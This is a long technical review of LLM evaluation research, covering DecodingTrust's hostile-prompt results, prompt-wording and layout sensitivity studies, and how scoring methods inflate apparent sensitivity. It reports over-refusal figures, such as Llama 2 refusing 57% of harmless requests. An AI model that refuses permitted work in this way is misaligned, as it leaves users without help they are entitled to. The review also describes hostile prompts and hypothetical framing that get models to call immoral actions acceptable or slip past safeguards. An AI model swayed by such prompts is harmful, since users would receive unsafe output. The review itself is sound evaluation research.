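In the machine ethics tests, the models labelled short descriptions of actions as "wrong" or "not wrong". Without demonstrations, GPT-4 got 96.1% right and GPT-3.5 got 92.7%. Wang and colleagues then counted how many of 200 immoral actions the models labelled acceptable when given misleading text. Averaged over five hostile prompts, the share rose from 4% to 54.5% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 19.9% for GPT-3.5.

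In a separate test, DecodingTrust left the instruction unchanged and added a sentence to the description of each action, such as "But it was accidental" or "But it did not happen". GPT-4 then labelled an average of 33% of the actions acceptable, and GPT-3.5 22.3%. These are probably not all errors. People usually blame someone less for an accident than for a deliberate act, so the added sentence may change the right answer.

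The fairness test asks whether a person described in 1990s US census data earned over $50,000 a year. The main measure is the gap between two groups, here men and women, in how often the model predicts a high income:

$$M = \big|P(\text{high} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{high} \mid \text{woman})\big|$$

Wang and colleagues placed 32 demonstrations before each question and tested the models on 200 people, a sample in which men and women were equally likely to have high incomes. With balanced demonstrations, the gap between men and women was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.033 for GPT-3.5. When every man in the demonstrations had a high income and no woman did, the gap grew to 0.28 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for GPT-3.5. The gaps with balanced demonstrations are small enough to be due to chance, since the standard error could be as large as 0.07 if the sample was half men and half women.

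### GPT-4 under ordinary and hostile prompts

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but more vulnerable to hostile prompts. Three of the tests allow a direct comparison:

| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-3.5, hostile | GPT-4, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of highest toxicity ratings | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
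| Agreement with stereotypes | 1% | 1% | 36% | 60% |
| Immoral actions labelled acceptable | 6% | 4% | 20% | 55% |

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on all three under hostile prompts. The evidence that it was safer under ordinary prompts is weaker. It was better at moral judgement and at protecting personal data in a conversation, but the two models were about level on toxicity and stereotypes, and GPT-4 had larger gaps in the fairness test.

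As with the planted triggers, DecodingTrust attributes this to GPT-4 following instructions more precisely. Some results fit this explanation well. Two of the hostile prompts in the ethics test told the models to treat wrong actions as "not wrong". GPT-4 then labelled all 200 actions acceptable, while GPT-3.5 did so for 20% with one prompt and 8.5% with the other. GPT-4 also gave fewer answers outside the allowed list in the AdvGLUE tests, which is independent evidence that it followed instructions better.

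But GPT-4 was not more susceptible than GPT-3.5 to every hostile instruction. A prompt that asked for a rule-breaking answer without specifying one misled GPT-3.5 more often (33%, against 14% for GPT-4). On a second dataset, drawn from text-based games, telling GPT-4 that it was an immoral assistant lowered its error rate from 35% to 16%, while the same prompt barely changed GPT-3.5's. These results better fit the narrower explanation that GPT-4 complied more when the prompt spelled out what to output.

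Even that doesn't explain why the added sentences about accidents, which contain no instruction, affected GPT-4 more. GPT-4 may have given more weight to the new facts.

The explanation is also too flexible. Wang and colleagues use precise instruction-following to explain both why GPT-4 protects personal data and why it passes on secrets. A proper test would measure how well many models follow harmless instructions, then check whether the models that follow them best are also the easiest to mislead. It would have to allow for differences in safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, produced no more toxic text under the hostile prompt than under the ordinary one.

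### From results to scores

An appendix to DecodingTrust turns each perspective into a score out of 100, where higher is better.

| Perspective | What the score averages | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 minus the highest toxicity, over four sets of openings and two system prompts | 47.00 | 41.00 | 80.00 |
| Stereotypes | 1 minus the rate of agreement, over three system prompts | 87.00 | 77.00 | 97.60 |
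| Privacy | 1 minus the leakage rate, over three tests | 70.13 | 66.11 | 97.39 |
| Ethics | Two clean accuracies and two rates of recognising immoral actions despite misleading text | 86.38 | 76.60 | 40.58 |
| Fairness | 1 minus the gap between groups, over three settings | 77.57 | 63.67 | 100.00 |

GPT-4's toxicity score of 41 is the average of about 76 under the ordinary prompt and 6.5 under the hostile one, so it doesn't reflect the model's performance under either prompt. The average would suit a service where half of all requests were hostile. If only one in a hundred were, the same results would give a score of 75.

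For ethics, the models' ranking depends on how the clean and misleading tests are weighted. GPT-4 averaged 97% on the clean tests and 56% on the misleading ones, and GPT-3.5 averaged 94% and 79%. With equal weights, GPT-3.5 leads by about 10 points, but GPT-4 would lead if fewer than about 12% of requests were misleading.

The privacy score has more specific problems. It measures email leakage by averaging how often the model gets the whole address, the part before the @, and the domain right. But some prompts supply the domain. In one such setting, GPT-4 got 21% of the addresses and 99.67% of the domains right, which counts as a 47% leak, although much of that is repetition of the prompt. For secrets, the score uses only one of the three question wordings, the one on which GPT-4 leaked most. The appendix gives the three privacy tests weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the published totals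 are plain averages. With the stated weights, GPT-4 would score 67.2 instead of 66.11.

A model can also get a high fairness score without predicting well. Four of the six small open models scored exactly 100. Predicting a low income for everyone would produce that score, because it leaves no gap between the groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher fairness score can go with weaker prediction. An accurate model can also score badly if the test data are unbalanced. If men in the data are 50 percentage points more likely than women to have high incomes, a perfect model has a gap of 0.5 and loses half the marks.

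Refusing to answer counts as safe in the toxicity, stereotype and privacy tests, where Llama 2 scored highest. In the ethics test, however, any response other than the expected label counts as an error. By that measure, Llama 2 misjudged 95% of immoral actions under hostile prompts, but some of those errors may have been refusals.

### One property or several?

Robustness concerns stability, while most of the other perspectives concern which behaviour is acceptable. A model that reveals passwords under every prompt is stable but fails on privacy. Unlike a typo, a hostile prompt changes the request itself, so the right response stays the same only if someone has chosen a rule that the model should not write abuse or leak data, whoever asks. Wang and colleagues accept that toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness are partly subjective, and they leave it to later work to test how well their measures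 match human judgement.

Later lists divide trustworthiness differently. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests 16 models on the first six, with toxicity under safety and stereotypes under fairness. Its main additions are truthfulness, which is not a separate perspective in DecodingTrust, and a test of exaggerated safety, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the harmless requests in that test. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) keeps the same six tested dimensions for language models.

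The boundaries between these categories are hard to apply in practice. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, sorted 144 workshop papers using categories from DecodingTrust and TrustLLM. They put toxicity under fairness and merged safety with machine ethics. One of the researchers and two language models labelled the papers separately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, each model's agreement with the researcher was 0.88 for privacy but only 0.51 to 0.53 for the merged ethics and safety category. Gupta and colleagues also criticise both benchmarks for listing dimensions without explaining how they interact.

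Tests on larger groups of models suggest that trustworthiness scores do not reflect a single underlying quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the variation in scores and fitted the data poorly, while three traits explained 77%. One of the three was strictness about refusing, with tests of harmful requests at one end and a test of over-refusal at the other. This trait was almost unrelated to another that included truthfulness.

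*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those sharing a label of refusal, bias or safety detection often ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders. Capability benchmarks with a shared label agreed much more consistently. The safety tests may disagree because a word like "bias" covers several different things, so the finding doesn't prove that they are badly made.

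In 2026, Deniz and colleagues reported their platform's results for more than 120 models on 46 tests. Models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests, and privacy scores were nearly independent of the other scores. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 3.8 points above its predecessor's, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower.

### Rewording tests of behaviour

DecodingTrust words each stereotype in three ways but averages the results, so it doesn't show how much phrasing affects them. Researchers have mostly studied rewording in tests of capability. In July 2026, a small team studied it in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

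The team had a language model rewrite each prompt in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing. They ran the rewrites on 14 models, and an LLM judge scored the answers. To save money, they started from only seven prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. Each model answered each original prompt 20 times and each rewrite four times.

The data did not support the expectation that stronger models would be steadier or that deeper changes to a prompt would have larger effects. A rewrite that made one model look worse often had no effect on another or made it look better. In the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt shifted nearly all the models' scores more than repeating the same prompt did. The evidence that rewording mattered was weaker for honesty and persuasion.

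The samples could be too small to show a real pattern. The judge scored honesty and persuasion as yes or no, and if a model's true rate is 50%, the average of four answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, so their scores had little room to move in one direction.

Presenting the request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The effect could have appeared by chance, since it rests on three original prompts and the 26 rewrites and three tests gave 78 combinations in which a pattern might turn up. It is still plausible, because earlier research had found that hypothetical framing can get past a model's safeguards. The framing may also change the question, since someone who asks about an imagined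 case may reasonably expect a different answer from someone who describes their own.

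## Tests of formatting, paraphrase and synonyms

The July 2026 team reworded its prompts without searching for rewrites that would do harm. Several larger capability tests work the same way. Researchers collect many equivalent ways of writing a request, run the model on each, and report how far apart the scores are.

### FormatSpread: changing only the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of a prompt and changed its layout. Their program, FormatSpread, treats a layout as a series of fields. Each field has a name (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for the text. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building layouts, lists what may vary:

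- the separator, such as a colon, a double colon, a dash or a new line
- the spacing and punctuation between fields
- the capitals in field names
- the labels of answer options, such as (A), [a] or II

The field name "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Because the field names and their order stay fixed, we can be more confident that two layouts mean the same thing than we can be in any test that swaps words.

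One task asks which kind of stereotype a short passage involves: gender, profession, race or religion. Here is an invented passage in two of the published layouts:

```
passage:Our new neighbour is a librarian, so he must be shy.
answer:
```

```
passage Our new neighbour is a librarian, so he must be shy.
answer
```

Accuracy was 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them when the permitted answers were ranked by the probability the model gave them. When scoring instead counted whether the output began with the right answer, the same two layouts scored 61% with colons and 33% without. The first result therefore doesn't show that colons are a bad choice. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much of the spread comes from the scoring.

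The spread is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. Running 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 answers, so FormatSpread works within a fixed budget, such as 40,000:

1. Give every layout a probability distribution for its accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original layout.
2. Draw a random number from each distribution and pick the layout with the highest draw.
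3. Run that layout on a small batch of new items and update its distribution. After s right answers out of n, it becomes $\text{Beta}(\alpha + s,\ \beta + n - s)$, where α and β describe the starting guess.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Spend the other half looking for the worst layout in the same way, picking the lowest draw and keeping the results so far.

This method, called Thompson sampling, soon stops testing layouts that are clearly neither best nor worst. With 51,200 answers, its estimate was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the same number of answers was divided equally among the layouts.

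Sclar and colleagues ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models. The abstract reports a largest spread of 76 points, on Llama 2 13B, but a search over 320 layouts found a spread of 87.6 points on Llama 2 70B. The same search on GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

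The two layouts behind the 87.6-point gap scored 92% and 4% on a task with two options. If both answers are equally common, a model whose answers were unrelated to the question would get about half right. The 4% suggests that the model could still tell the options apart but usually chose the wrong one.

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it grows as researchers try more layouts. Going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Most layouts score much closer to the average than the best and worst do. When Sclar and colleagues ran 500 layouts on Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 4 points on the median task.

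The layout that works better on one model often works worse on another. When one layout beat another on one model, it also won on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by sharing one good layout, and a benchmark that uses a single layout can favour one model by accident. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would reverse their order, also by at least 2 points.

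Improving a layout step by step doesn't work well either. Sclar and colleagues tested sets of three layouts, each made by one small change to the previous one. Accuracy rose with both changes or fell with both in about a third of the sets, which is what a random order would produce.

### Many wordings of one instruction

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models with reworded instructions on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an average of more than 200 versions of each instruction, and an annotator removed the 10% to 16% that were faulty. The study ran each remaining version on 100 items. Testing the 16 open models on these 25 tasks produced the study's 6.5 million instances, each consisting of one model answering one item under one instruction. The other 14 tasks used 7 to 12 human-written versions, and the study tested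 the four OpenAI models separately on a smaller scale.

Tiny edits to a prompt sometimes had large effects, and the same edit could help one model and hurt another. In requests for a word without a certain letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5 Large's accuracy by 28 points on average but raised accuracy by 46 points for Flan-T5 XL, a larger version of the same model. Replacing a comma with a colon in a rhyming question raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of the OpenAI models, from 8% to 85%.

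Mizrahi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every version of an instruction and approaches 0 as the orders diverge. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one instruction and ninth under another.

That example exaggerates the problem because it uses the most extreme pair of instructions for its task. These tasks average 175 instructions each, which form about 15,000 pairs. With only 100 items per instruction, some pairs would give sharply different results by chance. But chance can't explain all the differences, since the instructions produced statistically significant differences in performance on 21 of the 25 tasks.

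Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarise many scores depends on what the model is for:

| Use | Summary score |
|---|---|
| An application with one fixed instruction | Best wording |
| A developer's report on a new general model | Average over wordings |
| A platform with many tasks, where users can see the prompts | A combination of both |

The combined score is

$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \big[1 - (\text{best} - \text{average})\big]$$

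On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction but 0.17 on average. Multiplying its best score by one minus the gap between the two gives a combined score of 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A model that scored 0.50 under every instruction would have a combined score of 0.50, so it would rank above Falcon 7B on this measure but below it on best score.

The study includes no score for the worst wording, though the same reasoning supports using one when users write their own requests and mistakes have serious consequences. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of scores for socially sensitive tasks, such as classifying stereotypes.

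The best-wording score needs a check on new items, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, because chance can inflate it. If 240 instructions all had a true accuracy of 50% and chance affected each one independently, the highest score on 100 items would be about 64%.

Removing the faulty instructions hardly changed the models' ranking on any of the three summaries. Researchers who only want to rank models may therefore be able to skip the manual check. Those who want to measure how far harmless rewording lowers a score still need the check, because a faulty instruction can lower every model's score without changing their order.

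### POSIX: sensitivity without a right answer

Two models can both get an item wrong under every wording, one by giving the same wrong answer each time and the other by giving a different one. Their accuracy is identical, but the second is more sensitive to wording. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose an index that separates them. For a set of N equivalent prompts, it is

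$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\big|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}$$

Here y_j is the model's response to prompt x_j, L_j is the length of that response in tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to a response. The formula measures how much the probability of each response changes when another wording replaces the prompt that produced it. POSIX is the average of ψ over the sets of prompts in a dataset.

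Suppose two wordings both produce the one-token answer "B", with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. Accuracy is the same for both, but the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.5 differ by 0.59. The sum counts that difference once for each response, so ψ = (0.59 + 0.59) / 2 = 0.59. The index thus measures a change in confidence that might flip the answer on a harder item. The index also tends to rise when a model gives a larger number of distinct responses, spreads them more evenly, or gives responses that differ more in meaning.

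Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, layout changes gave sensitivity scores between 0.81 and 1.67, well above those for typos (0.07 to 0.53) and paraphrases (0.11 to 0.83). On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for every model except the two OLMo models. Part of the layout effect could be mechanical, because a layout that relabels the options from A–D to I–IV makes the answer "B" improbable even when the model still selects the same option.

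A single demonstration often helped a great deal. It lowered the layout index from 1.22 to 0.20 for the base version of Mistral 7B, though only from 1.46 to 1.39 for the instruction-tuned version. Second and third demonstrations usually added little. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads with both one and five demonstrations, but they didn't test prompts without any, so their findings are compatible with this result.

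POSIX can't replace accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence every time gets a score of zero, the best possible. It also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings. Calculating it requires the probability that the model assigns to any chosen response, which companies often don't provide for closed models.

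### Synonyms and sentence structure in newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest spreads come from models that are now outdated. Newer models seem steadier when only the layout changes. In Brittlebench, for example, the most harmful padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that word choice still affects scores.

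One study changed the samples and left the instruction alone. It used MMLU, AMEGA (135 open-ended questions about 20 clinical cases) and 1,000 reading questions from SQuAD. Each benchmark had one version with synonyms and another with altered sentence structure. Unlike AdvGLUE, neither version was made by searching for changes that mislead models.

To test synonyms, the team asked Llama 3.3 70B to replace words without changing the meaning or the specialist terms. The model had to list its replacements, and in SQuAD it could not change the answer's wording in the passage. To vary sentence structure, the team used a grammar parser to identify parts such as the subject and object, and fixed rules to determine which changes were possible. For example, a sentence needs a subject and a direct object to become passive. Llama then rewrote the main clause and left embedded clauses unchanged.

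| Test | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But they report no human check of the altered questions, and their own example casts doubt on whether these are equivalent to the originals. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". Both original names are established terms in psychology, which Llama was instructed to keep. A student who knows Maslow could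 probably still choose correctly, but the altered question also tests whether the student can recognize his theory under an unfamiliar name.

The SQuAD results support this explanation. The right answer kept its wording in those tests, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than changes of structure. Synonyms can also change more of an item because they can appear anywhere in it. The structural rules apply only to some sentences, and in the published example they did not change the answer options.

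In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts with specialist terms and explicit instructions had more stable results. If precise terms help a model settle on one interpretation of a request, replacing them should do more damage than replacing ordinary words. They also found that higher average performance went with lower variance, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and consistency.

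Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on MMLU when synonyms replaced words in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. They conclude that greater size can sometimes make a model more fragile.

The MMLU result probably reflects how far each model's score could fall. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, so a weak model can't lose many points. The last column below shows the points lost divided by the part of the clean score above 25%.

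| Model | Clean accuracy | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models were the more robust, and size made little difference among the Gemma models.

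The rankings also changed less than the paper's claims about brittle leaderboards imply. Scores fell most on MMLU, but the order of the models hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98 for synonyms and 0.99 for sentence structure, where 1 means the same order. The correlations were lower for SQuAD and AMEGA, between 0.87 and 0.93. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th when synonyms were substituted, but the models that overtook it had started less than half a point behind.

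### Methods that reduce the sensitivity

Developers who can't retrain a model can rewrite its prompts instead. Xie and colleagues built a program that adds specialist terms and explicit constraints to a request. It reduced the variance in code-generation performance by 40.7%, which is a reduction of about 23% in the standard deviation.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares four remedies for sensitivity to prompt format on eight open models and 52 tasks. Some of the remedies retrain the model, and others work through the prompt. The paper also tests how format changes affect GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the leading models at the time.

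Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, studied larger changes, including paraphrases. They trained four open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from types of task not included in the training. Each dataset came with several templates, which are human-written prompts with slots for the sample.

The simplest remedy is to train on all the templates instead of one. This worked best when each batch of training examples used a single template. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score on the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363. The score measures overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, several methods that used multiple templates lowered the worst-template score.

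Two more elaborate methods rarely did better. PPCL penalises a model when different wordings lead to different output probabilities. CoIN trains it to represent wordings of the same question similarly and different questions differently. Both methods partly worked as intended under training conditions, but the effect largely disappeared on new tasks. With every method Sadrieh and Štefánik used, performance still differed by 40% to 57% between the best and worst templates.

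Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, argues that comparing whole templates misses much of the problem. Suppose template A gets item 1 right and item 2 wrong, while template B does the reverse. Both score 50%, so the gap between the templates is zero, yet the result on every item depends on the wording. The thesis measures this with

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the best and worst template}}{\text{average gap between the best and worst result on each item}}$$

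In the example, ρ = 1 − 0/1 = 1. If template A were better on every item, ρ would be 0. Across the models and test datasets, ρ averaged 54%, so a best-to-worst comparison like FormatSpread's would miss about half of the variation on individual items. Some of that variation may come from guessing, since a model that guesses anew under each template would also produce a high ρ. The average was lower for the larger model in both families, which is consistent with guessing.

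Sadrieh also proposes a change to training. Training calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter, and normally averages the gradients from different templates. On Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, discards the values closest to zero, checks whether the positive or negative values have the larger total size, and averages only the values with that sign. If three templates give +3, +2 and −4 for one parameter, the ordinary average is about 0.33. The positive values total 5 and the negative value has a size of 4, so Prompt-TIES averages only +3 and +2, which gives 2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards values at random instead of by size.

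Both methods nearly halved the variance on individual items, with little loss of accuracy, in the two smallest models, which had 1 billion parameters or fewer. These were the only models in which training could change every parameter. The 8-billion-parameter models were trained by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute, so the thesis offers little evidence that the gain would carry over to models of the size that most people use.

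## How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Most of the spreads in the previous section depend on a program that decides which answers are right. If the program scores answers more accurately under one layout than another, a model can appear sensitive to layout even when its answers are equally good. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* and concluded that scoring causes much of the sensitivity that earlier studies had attributed to the models.

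### Comparing the probabilities of the options

A program can score a multiple-choice test without letting the model write anything. It gives the model the question, reads off how probable each permitted answer is as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. If the permitted answers are letters, it compares one token per option. For longer answers, it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, also divides by the length of the option, because long options would otherwise tend to lose:

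$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an option and ℓ is its length in tokens.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters works only if the model is about to give one of them. One of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows this template will start with "I". Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.002 and "B" 0.001. Its full reply would be "I have chosen option B", which is correct. The scoring program compares only the answer letters, so it records A and marks the model wrong.

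In some models, the most probable answer letter often differs from the answer the model writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the two differed for 51.4% of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers on MMLU. The model's accuracy was 34.9% when scored by the most probable letter and 41.0% when scored by the written answer. For Mixtral 8x7B, the two differed on only 9.0% of questions, and accuracy was almost the same either way. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to perturbations than the most probable letters, except in a Mistral model where the two matched.

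### Matching text by rule

The other common method is to let the model write a reply and then search it for a pattern, such as whatever follows "Final answer:". The program may fail to find the answer, or find it but fail to match it to the answer key, as when the model writes "2$" and the key has "2.00". Some tests give partial credit for shared words, so on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, "Fifty years" gets only half credit if the expected answer is "50 years".

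Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of failure on 36 open models and 15 tasks. They compared the scoring rules with an LLM judge that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On maths problems, the rules lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program couldn't find an answer. On questions about a passage, the rules lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy by 28.7 points. The program found practically every answer, but Gemma's answers were too wordy to match the key. On multiple-choice tests, the rules moved Qwen3 32B down nearly 18 places in the ranking.

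These tests kept the wording of the instruction fixed, so they don't measure prompt sensitivity. But a new wording that makes a model wordier can lower its score in the same way, even when its answers stay correct.

### Twelve templates, scored two ways

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates for the multiple-choice tests vary the instruction, the option labels and the requested reply format.

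They scored the three multiple-choice tests by option probabilities, which they could do only for the open models. These were ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, on school science, and GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science. For NarrativeQA they measured word overlap, and for MATH they used a program that recognises equivalent expressions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no rule-based scorer. For all six tests, they then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's written reply, and had it decide whether the two answers matched.

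On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge scoring the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. The paper reports a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 0.025, so 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017.

The lowest score, 0.25, is what guessing would get on four options. Four of the 12 templates label the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. If those four scored 0.25 and the other eight scored 0.90, the standard deviation would be 0.31, close to the reported value. The scoring program may have kept comparing letters when the model was about to give a number, though Hua and colleagues don't publish the score for each template.

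They also calculated how well the ranking of the models under one template matched the ranking under another, averaged over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Automatic scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

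(The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for NarrativeQA.)

The rise from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge is the largest among the five benchmarks scored both ways. On GPQA, the order of the models still changed a good deal under the judge, but small changes in accuracy can cause this when models have similar scores.

Rankings on MATH were already stable under automatic scoring, which Hua and colleagues credit to the well-designed scoring program. The MATH templates also vary the prompt less than the others do, mostly by swapping short labels around the question, such as "Problem" and "Solution", and changing the demonstrations. The result is therefore weak evidence that better scoring rules would make scores stable under larger changes of wording.

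Hua and colleagues also found low variation under the judge for an older model, Llama-2-7B-chat, so the use of newer models does not explain it. The standard deviation fell from 0.141 under automatic scoring to 0.018 under the judge, and average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, switching to a judge meant both that the model wrote out its answer and that another model marked it. Hua and colleagues did not also mark the written answers with a simple rule, so we can't tell from their results how much the judge contributed. The 2024 studies suggest that reading the written answer accounts for a good part of the gain. Romanou and colleagues' 2026 results don't depend on option probabilities either, because their program reads the letter from a tag in the written reply. A model could still lose marks if it leaves out the tag.

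### Questions that flip while the average stays put

Sadrieh's thesis showed that a stable average can hide answers that change with the template. Hua and colleagues' human checks show the same thing. Three students marked 3,600 answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. The model was always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions, but on the other 27% it was right under some templates and wrong under others.

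| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is hard to accept for GPQA, where 24 of the 50 questions flipped. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring can't be the cause. The models also ran without random sampling, so the flips don't come from drawing a different answer each time.

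Guessing probably explains many of the disagreements between templates. GPQA is hard for a small model, and a guess among four options can be right under some templates and wrong under others. SimpleQA requires the model to produce a name or a date, so a guess will nearly always be wrong, and a question answered incorrectly under all 12 templates counts as agreement.

The percentages also overstate the problem for someone who switches between two wordings, because 12 templates give each question many chances to flip. The students' marks can be used to estimate how often two templates would disagree. On ARC-Challenge, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 across templates. If Gemma 2 answered about 90% of the 50 questions correctly, two templates picked at random would disagree on about 4% of them. On GPQA, where kappa was 0.67, they would disagree on at most 16%.

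So the judge's scores are good evidence that the choice between these templates barely affects a model's average, but they give little reason to think a user would get the same answer to a given question with each template.

### The choice of templates and judge

GPT-4o wrote the templates as fluent paraphrases. They contain no typos and were not chosen to hurt performance. The findings therefore apply to tests like those of Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues, but not to tests that use misspelled questions or adversarial perturbations. The number of templates is less of a concern, since Hua and colleagues report similar results on ARC-Challenge with more than 100 templates.

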